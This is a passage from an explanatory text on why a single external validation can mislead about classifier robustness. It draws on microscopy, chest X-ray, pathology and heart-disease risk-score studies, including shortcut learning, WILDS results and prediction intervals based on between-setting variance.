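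A biologist with only Test3 would see the problem with the Golgi but would be misled about endosomes. They might collect more training images to help DeepLoc tell endosomes from ER, which would do little about the more common mistake on Test4. The difference would also affect counts of the predicted labels. If all seven classes were equally common, about 6% of the cells that DeepLoc labelled as Golgi would be endosomes under the Test3 error rates, and about 19% under the Test4 rates. Someone who counted Golgi cells before and after a change of microscope could mistake that increase for a biological change.

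DeepLoc's error rose sharply on both shifted test sets, so neither would have made it look robust overall. It would have passed one and failed the other only under a particular error limit, such as 6%. The evidence from COOS-7 is about individual classes and the choice of classifier. Lu and colleagues conclude cautiously that validation on a single out-of-sample dataset "may not be sufficient" to show that a classifier is robust in general.

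### Limits of the study

Test4 has only one plate per protein, and its seven classes come from at most four plates, because the second microscope imaged only four. There are thousands of cells per class, so chance in sampling cells cannot explain a fall in sensitivity from 99% to 68%. But cells on one plate share the same conditions, so a single unusual plate could have produced the whole fall. Test3 is only slightly better, with two plates per protein. The study shows that the errors can differ between datasets, but not how much they usually differ.

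The day, the microscope and the institution that grew the cells also changed together in Test4, so nobody can tell from the results which of them made DeepLoc confuse endosomes with the Golgi. A crossed design, with every combination of day and microscope, could separate the effects of those two. The public dataset, *COOS-7 (Cells Out Of Sample 7-Class)*, now gives the plate, well, date and microscope for each image, so other researchers can compare individual plates, but they still can't separate the effects of changes that always occurred together.

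Lu and colleagues report one number for each classifier and no repeated training runs. Networks that differ only in their random starting values can make somewhat different errors on shifted data, so retraining might change the ranking of the four DeepLoc versions. The images were also unusually clean because the team had picked visually distinct proteins and removed poor wells, so errors could well be higher in ordinary laboratory work.

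### Newer microscopy models

The classifiers in COOS-7 date from 2019 or earlier. Researchers have since trained much larger networks on millions of microscope images, but results still vary between batches and laboratories. Alex Lu, who led the COOS-7 study, later helped test some of these networks in *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026). The paper compared features from seven sources, including hand-designed measurements and networks trained on either ordinary photographs or microscope images. Its test images come from Cell Painting, a method that stains many parts of the cell at once.

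In one of Hayir and colleagues' tasks, a model takes cells treated with one drug and ranks other drugs by how similar their cells look. Drugs that work in the same way should rank highly. The researchers counted the drugs for which this happened more than chance would explain, using a threshold that about 5% of drugs would pass by luck. Every model did best when it could use all the images. When the comparison drugs had to come from a different institution, every model fell below 5%, so the models had almost no success across laboratories on this task. Part of the drop may come from added noise, because the restricted version averages fewer images per drug.

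The models did better at the easier task of finding other images of cells treated with the same drug. With 301 drugs, random guessing would succeed about 0.33% of the time, and even the weakest models did about ten times better than that in the hardest setting. All the models did substantially worse in this setting, in which Hayir and colleagues ruled out images from the same position on the plate rather than images from the same institution. Many experiments put each drug in the same well every time, so features that reflect the well's position can help to identify the drug. A test set from another institution with the same layout would probably leave this shortcut in place, so a good result on it would be little evidence that a model works on plates with a different layout.

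No model was best in every setting. CLOOME, a network trained on cell images together with chemical structures, was among the best at grouping genes with similar functions when it could use all the images, but it lost its advantage when the comparison images had to come from another batch. Hayir and colleagues found that the uncertainty ranges of the strongest methods overlapped in most settings, so small differences in rank mean little.

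High scores on microscopy benchmarks can also be misleading. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, found that networks with random, untrained weights did about as well as leading models in many settings on the same kinds of tests. Such a network has learned nothing about biology, so the score of a model that only matches it may come from crude differences in the images, such as brightness.

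More varied training data seems to help. In *CHAMMI-75*, Agrawal, Peters and colleagues (2025) assembled images from 75 studies and trained a network on them. A version trained on only the two most common types of microscopy scored 13% lower than one trained on twelve rarer types. The full network also outperformed older ones at classifying red blood cells when the classifier was trained on images from one of two blood banks, in Switzerland and Canada, and tested on images from the other. However, two blood banks are a small sample of sites. The network's features also still grouped images mainly by source study, and Agrawal and colleagues recommend correcting for this before comparing cells across studies.

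*Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (Isselmann, Göksu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for the task in COOS-7. The researchers applied networks trained on ordinary photographs or on one large collection of cell images to OpenCell, a collection from a different project that labels its proteins by a different method. Without further training, the best of these networks produced features about as useful as those of a network trained on OpenCell. But the researchers trained the final classifier on labelled OpenCell images. The result is good news for a laboratory that can label some of its own images, but it does not show that a finished classifier would work in a new laboratory.

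Work on tissue slides comes closer to isolating the effect of the instrument, because researchers can scan the same slide on several machines. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) summarise recent findings from rescanned slides. The AUROC of large pathology models stays mostly stable across scanners, but their predicted probabilities shift, so a fixed threshold gives a different sensitivity on each scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that neither a model's size nor the amount of its training data reliably predicted its robustness to a change of scanner.

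Gao and colleagues saw a similar gap between ranking and decisions. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast tumours, using images from two scanners and testing on a third, with each of the three scanners held out in turn. Networks that learned by imitating a large model ranked cells on the unseen scanner slightly better than networks trained on expert labels alone, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 compared with 0.87. But with a threshold chosen on the two training scanners, they were no better at deciding which cells were dividing. On one scanner, a network labelled 21% of the cells as dividing when the true share was 35%.

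Some of these instrument effects may be easy to correct. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined nearly identical slices of tissue under 91 combinations of scanner and stain. Changing the scanner seemed to move all the features by roughly the same amount in the same direction, which a simple correction could undo. Gao and colleagues also recovered much of the lost performance by adjusting the threshold with only a few unlabelled images from the new scanner, but their correction relied on a large model that still worked well on that scanner's images.

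## Hospital images: when a second hospital hides the fault

Developers of medical image classifiers often support a claim of robustness with a good result at one hospital that supplied none of the training images. Such a result is better evidence than a good result on a random held-out set, since classifiers usually do worse at hospitals they were not trained on. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms from studies published between 2015 and early 2021 that included a test on outside data. Of these, 70 (81%) did at least slightly worse on the outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

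The other 16 algorithms performed no worse on the outside images, but this does not show that they are robust. Yu and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, gave two reasons for doubt. The outside images may be unusually clear cases, or they may contain clues to the diagnosis that are unrelated to the disease, such as a marker or a line of text. In the study with the largest improvement, the outside dataset was a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples.

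### A hospital's identity as a shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They had 112,120 X-rays from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana for testing. The table gives each network's AUROC on images it had not seen:

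| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did clearly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Neither network's drop in performance in Indiana was statistically significant, partly because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with no drop or with a bigger drop than at Mount Sinai. A developer who had only the Indiana data for an outside test might have reported that the network generalised.

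Zech and colleagues' network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Yet on each hospital's images separately, it was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled figure was high because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

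A network can easily learn to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of the regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

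Mount Sinai's own images contained shortcuts too. A network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no mistakes in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41% and 33%. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only after looking through the images by hand.

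To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. Only the split of the cases between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, held-out images from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
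| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a network did on held-out images from the two training hospitals, the worse it did in Indiana. Each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the order of the five networks there could be partly due to chance. But the gap between the held-out and Indiana results was statistically significant for all four unbalanced training sets, and it was almost zero for the balanced one.

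The outside data exposed the shortcut in this experiment, but they might have hidden it at the natural disease rates. At those rates, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana AUROC of the three (0.815), although its scores clearly depended on the hospital. This is possibly because a shortcut based on a hospital's identity does little harm to the AUROC when all the test images come from one place. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the harm would appear only with a fixed threshold or a mix of images from several hospitals.

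### Shortcuts that two hospitals share

A shortcut that works at the first hospital can also work at the second for the same reason. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show the tube, which is easier to see than the pneumothorax itself. Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays at each hospital show a tube. A classifier that only detected tubes would have a sensitivity of 80% at both, and a test at the second hospital would seem to confirm the first result. In an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patients yet, the same classifier would miss nearly every case.

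In 2020, several teams risked this kind of mistake by training COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned. Their first dataset combined COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used. The second seemed safer because both the positive and negative images came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

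Each network had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so each lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left/right markers, the corners of the image and arrows drawn on it. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to alter images until a second network can't distinguish them from real ones. They used it to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and the image borders too.

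Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. When they replaced the marker on one negative image with the marker from a positive image, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the odds from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

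Some of these shortcuts would also work at another hospital, so a test there would not reveal them. Patients were positioned differently in the positive and negative images, and part of this difference was the same in both datasets. In images from hospitals they had not been trained on, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If men were more likely than women to be infected at both the training and test hospitals, for example, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men.

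DeGrave and colleagues therefore warned that external testing alone may not detect a model that relies on shortcuts, and concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their evidence supports the warning better than the estimate, because they showed that shortcuts can carry over to new hospitals but did not measure how much of the remaining AUROC depended on them. They recommend checking which features a classifier uses as well as testing it on external data. Checking the features can reveal shortcuts that an external test would miss, but someone still has to recognise that a highlighted feature is irrelevant to the disease.

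### When two unseen hospitals disagree

Even without a shared shortcut, the result can depend on which outside hospital a developer tests on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with realistic shifts. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, collected from five hospitals in the Netherlands. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains breast cancer that has spread to the lymph node. Half of the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

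The networks learned from three of the hospitals. Koh and colleagues used the fourth for validation, which here means choosing the training settings and the moment to stop training, and the fifth for the final test. They compared standard training with three methods that are meant to help with new sources. CORAL makes the network's features statistically similar across the training hospitals, IRM looks for features that can be used in the same way at each of them, and Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest error. They trained ten networks with each method, changing only the random seed. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets:

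| Source of the patches | Standard | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (held-out patches) | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |

The networks with standard training were about 15 points less accurate at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, although they had seen neither in training. The order of the methods also reversed. A developer who picked the best method at the fourth hospital would have chosen CORAL or IRM, which were 6 to 11 points less accurate than standard training at the fifth. Their lead at the fourth hospital was only 1.3 points, which is small enough to be chance, so a careful developer would have called the methods equal there. That conclusion would also have been wrong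 for the fifth hospital, where standard training beat CORAL by far more than chance can easily explain.

Choosing between runs of the same method was no easier. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, two networks that differ only in their random seed are typically about seven points apart at the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues found that some networks did well everywhere, but they could not reliably identify these from the training and validation data. This was partly because they had stopped each run when its accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which made the runs look more alike there. They now ask researchers who submit results on this dataset to train ten networks instead of the usual three.

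When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the hospital's patches were not simply too hard to classify. They also note that other researchers had closed the accuracy gap on a similar dataset by varying the colours of the training images, since the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. But a developer has to know about a weakness to fix it, and could have learned little from the result at the fourth hospital about how serious this one was.

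A gap this large may be unusual. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the final test because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they left datasets out of WILDS if the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. Camelyon17-WILDS therefore shows how much results from two outside hospitals can differ, but not how much they usually do. Koh and colleagues conclude only that testing on a single different hospital "might be insufficient".

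### Newer chest X-ray and pathology models

More recent work has found similar disagreements. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four large public collections and tested every network on all four. CheXpert comes from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. The networks had to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and pneumothorax, as well as X-rays with no abnormal finding. These are the average AUROCs for one type, ResNet101:

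| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.816 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.880 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.498 | 0.872 | 0.499 | 0.860 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| PadChest | 0.601 | 0.562 | 0.817 | 0.943 |

If PadChest had been the only outside dataset, all three networks trained on American data would have looked robust. The one trained on CheXpert, which comes from Stanford, even did better on PadChest's Spanish images than on new Stanford images. But on each other's data, the American networks scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and several of those scores were no better than guessing.

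ResNet101 is one of the more extreme cases, but for 19 of the 28 networks in the study, the best and worst outside AUROCs were at least 0.2 apart. Some networks also did poorly on PadChest. Among those trained on MIMIC-CXR, one type scored 0.84 there and another 0.49. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network with only one random seed, so some of this variation may come from chance differences between runs, as in Camelyon17-WILDS.

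Scores near 0.5 between two American hospitals are surprisingly low, especially since the same program labeled both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Differences in how the institutions processed the images before releasing them may partly explain the low scores. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, as in the study by Zech and colleagues seven years earlier.

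In pathology, developers now start from foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve of them and found that they were more robust to shifts than older networks, but that their robustness depended on the type of shift. Yajnik and colleagues altered images in the most damaging way they could find within a set limit, then averaged the AUROC over a range of limits. The average was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blurring, rotating, cropping or zooming, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes of stain and colour, and only 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. A developer who tested only on rotated and blurred images would have seen almost no problem.

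Yajnik and colleagues also sorted each dataset into five groups of similar-looking images, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The better foundation models' AUROC was on average about 0.07 lower than with random splits. But the standard deviation across the left-out groups was 0.09 to 0.12, so a test on one group could easily have shown no drop, or a drop several times the average. The researchers made the groups as different from each other as they could, so results may vary less between real hospitals. Larger models were more robust only up to about 600 million parameters.

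### Whether these failures are covariate shift

Most of these cases mix covariate shift with other kinds of shift, so a sceptic could say that they reveal little about robustness to covariate shift itself. In the pneumonia study, for example, the disease was nearly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, partly because most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too ill to be moved to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues also labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays more liberally, counting a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The same image might therefore have had different labels at the two hospitals, which would be concept shift.

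The difference in disease rates can't explain the lower AUROCs by itself, because the AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positive cases. The labelling rules could explain part of the loss between NIH and Mount Sinai. They are less likely to explain the loss in the experiment with artificial disease rates, because performance in Indiana was lower whether most of the training cases came from the hospital with liberal labels or the one with stricter labels.

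DeGrave and colleagues checked this for COVID-19 by relabeling the Spanish images so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The networks still did much worse on outside data. The team's edited X-rays are also examples of covariate shift in the strict sense, because moving a marker does not change whether the patient is ill.

Camelyon17-WILDS is probably the closest of these datasets to a pure covariate shift between real hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumours by hand, every hospital has the same proportion of tumour patches, and the main difference is the staining, which doesn't change whether a patch contains tumour. The comparison by Rafferty and Rajan is weaker evidence about covariate shift because the labels came from several systems, and two radiologists who checked a sample from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR often disagreed with the labels.

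It may be impossible to tell from chest X-ray data alone whether p(y|x) differs between two hospitals. A network can tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so the two datasets have hardly any inputs in common on which to compare it. Good results are also hard to interpret. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on carelessly labelled X-rays could do better at a second hospital simply because a doctor had selected and labelled clear examples there.

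## Heart-disease risk scores: what 1,603 external validations show

Most of the imaging studies compared between two and five sources, which can show that a classifier's results differ between datasets but not how much they usually differ. Heart-disease research has a much longer record of such comparisons. A clinical risk score is a formula that turns a few facts about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood pressure, into the probability of an event such as death within 30 days. It becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold, for example by asking for a second opinion whenever the predicted risk of dying in surgery is above 5%. Many developers publish the whole formula, so other researchers can test the same model on their own patients.

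Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 heart-disease risk scores. The scores came from a Tufts Medical Center registry of models for people who have cardiovascular disease or are at risk of it. Of these scores, 239 (51%) had just one external validation, and only 69 (15%) had five or more. Many others in the registry had none, so the analysis could not include them. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, found no external validation for 807 of the registry's 1,382 models.

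### Nine tests of one bleeding score

The CRUSADE score estimates the risk of major bleeding in patients with one type of heart attack. The first external validation, on patients in Spain, appeared in 2010, a year after the score itself. Eight more followed:

| Year of publication | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| 2011 | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| 2014 | 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
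| 2014 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| 2015 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 2015 | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| 2015 | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 2015 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.88 |
| 2017 | 0.64 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

A doctor who had read only the first study might have expected an AUROC of at least 0.77 at their own hospital. Only two of the eight later results were that high, and one was barely better than guessing.

The first confidence interval was valid, but it reflects the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients, so it applies to patients like those in the Spanish study. When van Leeuwen and colleagues combined all nine results, the average AUROC was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the interval from the first study. They also calculated a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true AUROC in a new setting 95% of the time. It ran from 0.50, which is no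 better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good.

### Separating real differences from noise

The prediction interval comes from a model with two levels:

true AUROC in a dataset = the score's average AUROC + the effect of that setting

observed AUROC = true AUROC in that dataset + sampling noise

The effects of the settings have a standard deviation of tau, the between-dataset spread. The standard deviation of the sampling noise is the study's standard error (SE), which gets smaller as the study includes more patients. Tau does not depend on study size, because it measures real differences between settings. For CRUSADE, the estimate of tau was 0.09.

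A single dataset provides no information about tau. The first CRUSADE result is consistent both with a score that has an AUROC of 0.82 everywhere and with one that averages 0.69 but happened to do well in Spain. With only one study, the standard software sets tau to zero, so the prediction interval equals the confidence interval.

Two validations are not much better than one for estimating tau, the standard deviation of true AUROC across populations. Suppose they give AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.03. Sampling noise alone often produces a difference that large, so the usual methods would estimate tau at zero. Even if tau were 0.05, two studies of this size would give an estimate of zero about 39% of the time.

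Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore used all 469 scores together. They assumed that each score has its own tau and that the logarithms of these values follow a bell curve, then fitted this curve to the 1,603 results. The average tau was 0.055, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Someone with only one validation of a new heart-disease score can't estimate its tau, but can use this average instead.

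### Calculating the interval for a new setting

The 95% prediction interval is:

estimated average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + tau²)

Here SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and tau² allows for the difference between that average and the new setting. For the nine CRUSADE studies, SE is about 0.033 and tau is 0.09. The interval is then 0.50 to 0.88 (0.69 ± 0.19), which matches the published interval apart from rounding.

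With a single validation, it is easy to use the wrong standard error. The first CRUSADE study had a standard error of about 0.026, which covers only sampling noise. If we put that into the formula with the average tau of 0.055, we get 0.82 ± 0.12, or 0.70 to 0.94. This is already much wider than the reported 0.77 to 0.87, but it is really a confidence interval for the score's average AUROC, because the Spanish setting may itself differ from the average. The new setting may also differ from the average, perhaps in the opposite direction, so tau² has to be counted twice:

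0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.026² + 0.055² + 0.055²) = 0.82 ± 0.16, or 0.66 to 0.98

Even this interval was too narrow for CRUSADE. Four of the eight later results were below 0.66, by more than sampling noise can easily explain. One reason is that CRUSADE's performance varies unusually widely. With its estimated tau of 0.09, the interval would have run from 0.57 to the maximum of 1 and included seven of the eight results. If the estimated distribution of tau is right, only about one score in 40 has a tau that high. Part of the 0.09 may also be chance, because nine studies give only a rough estimate of tau.

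The other reason is that the first result happened to be the highest of the nine. A reader could have partly allowed for this, because the average AUROCs of the 469 scores were centred on 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A first result of 0.82 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. A Bayesian calculation that starts from those figures lowers the forecast for CRUSADE from 0.82 to about 0.78, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.92.

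Van Leeuwen and colleagues checked their intervals by using the first few validations of each score to predict the next one. When they used only one validation and ignored tau, the next result fell outside the 95% interval far more than 5% of the time. Intervals based on the registry's average tau contained the next result close to 95% of the time, even after a single validation. Once a score had five validations, estimating tau from those validations worked about as well. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025 as *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, they therefore limit their criticism of the usual methods to scores with fewer than five validations, which make up 85% of the scores.

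A newer method, described by Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, widens the interval for a different reason. A team that developed its score again from a new sample of patients would get a somewhat different formula. For a score that predicts death after a heart attack, allowing for this widened the interval in one external validation from 0.73–0.83 to 0.72–0.84. The method does not account for differences between settings, so a forecast for another hospital would still need tau.

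### Why more validations stop helping

Each additional validation makes the estimate of a score's average more precise, but the next hospital can still differ from that average. The table shows the margins of error if tau is known to be 0.05 and every study is as precise as the first CRUSADE validation:

| Validations | Margin for the average AUROC | Margin for the AUROC in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
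| 1 | ±0.11 | ±0.15 |
| 5 | ±0.05 | ±0.11 |
| 20 | ±0.02 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | ±0.01 | ±0.10 |

The right-hand column never falls below 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.10. A score with an average AUROC of 0.7 could therefore have an AUROC anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Van Leeuwen and colleagues consider 0.6 poor and 0.8 good.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after major heart surgery, is the closest real example of a score with unlimited validations. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recalculated the intervals after each of its 83 validations. When they assumed tau was zero, almost no uncertainty remained after about 50 validations. When they estimated tau, the confidence interval for the average kept shrinking, but the prediction interval levelled off at a substantial width. Wessler and colleagues counted 94 validations of EuroSCORE, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.90, and found a wide range for each of the ten most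 frequently tested scores.

The ±0.10 limit applies when nothing else is known about the new setting. Wessler and colleagues had clinicians judge how closely the patients in each validation resembled those used to develop the score. The median AUROC was 0.78 for closely related groups, 0.75 for related ones and 0.70 for distantly related ones. A hospital whose patients resemble the original ones can therefore expect a somewhat better result than the overall average, but the best way to reduce the uncertainty is to test the score at that hospital. The lay abstract of the 2025 paper recommends such a test. The same reasoning applies to hospitals that all use one sepsis model.

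### Patients, measurements and time

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 paper by Ben Van Calster and three colleagues, had already argued that nobody can validate a model once and for all. Ewout Steyerberg co-wrote both that paper and the analysis of the 469 scores, so the analysis is not an independent check on the paper, although the registry is public. The 2023 paper gives three reasons to expect performance to vary.

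Patients differ between places even when studies use the same inclusion rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model tested had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres. A model that predicts death from COVID-19 in hospital had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The accuracy of its predicted probabilities varied even more. In a new place, the number of deaths could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number predicted.

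For a score with a threshold, such differences can change what a negative result means. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, which doctors use to identify patients unlikely to have a clot. Among the hospital outpatients for whom researchers developed the score, 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. Among patients who went to a family doctor, 12% of the low-risk group did, because doctors there suspected clots in a different mix of people.

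Measurements also vary. A related Wells score, for clots in the lung, includes a judgement of whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot, and doctors who assess the same patient often disagree on it. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, clinicians recorded between about 0% and 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy, partly because some asked more thoroughly. A model that learned its weights from rough measurements can do worse when a hospital switches to more precise ones.

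The third reason is change over time, which the AUROC alone may not reveal. One example is EuroSCORE's performance on 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so the score still ranked patients about as well as before. But a hospital that asked for a second opinion above a predicted risk of 5% would by then have done so for a patient with average predicted risk, even though the actual death rate was well below 5%.

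Errors in predicted probabilities are often easier to correct than poor ranking. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model tested in eight countries. They measured its calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The prediction interval for the slope in a new country ran from 0.41 to 1.58. After researchers re-estimated the underlying death rate in each country and left the rest of the formula unchanged, the interval narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08. This correction needs data from the new country, and a good result in another country cannot replace those data.

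Van Calster and colleagues say that consistently good external validation results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, though not a guarantee. But they question some journals' requirement that papers on new models include an external validation, because it may encourage authors to report whichever setting gave a favourable result.

Later papers have mostly built on this argument. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, conclude that validation should be a continuing process, and *From bedside to bench* holds that no tool is ever fully validated. Some researchers have started to plan studies this way. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses a COVID-19 model's results in other UK regions to calculate how many patients a test of the model in London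 would need. The calculation uses the predictive distribution for a new region because the published confidence intervals describe only the average across regions.

### Objections to the evidence

Much of the spread may come from the patients rather than from faults in the score, because the AUROC tends to be lower where patients are alike. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) tested 104 scores on patients from clinical trials, who tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the trials. For each trial, they also calculated the AUROC that a score would have had if its predicted risks had been correct for those patients. They attributed about half of the fall to the narrower range of patients and the rest to errors in the scores. Van Calster and colleagues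 put the share due to the patients at about a third.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues could not make this calculation because they had published results but not individual patients' records. If differences in the range of patients accounted for half of the variance between settings, the remaining tau would be about 0.039, and the margin for a new setting would still be at least ±0.08. But a change in the mix of patients is covariate shift, so a claim of robustness to covariate shift has to allow for its effects. A hospital that wants to know which patients are most likely to bleed gains little from a score that doesn't separate them from the rest, even if the formula is correct.

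A more serious problem is that the validations did not all measure the same thing. Studies can differ in how they define an outcome such as major bleeding and in how long they follow patients, and treatments differ too. These differences can change p(y|x), so tau measures the combined effect of several kinds of shift. Tau is the right quantity for forecasting how well a score will perform at the next hospital, but it probably overstates the effect of covariate shift alone.

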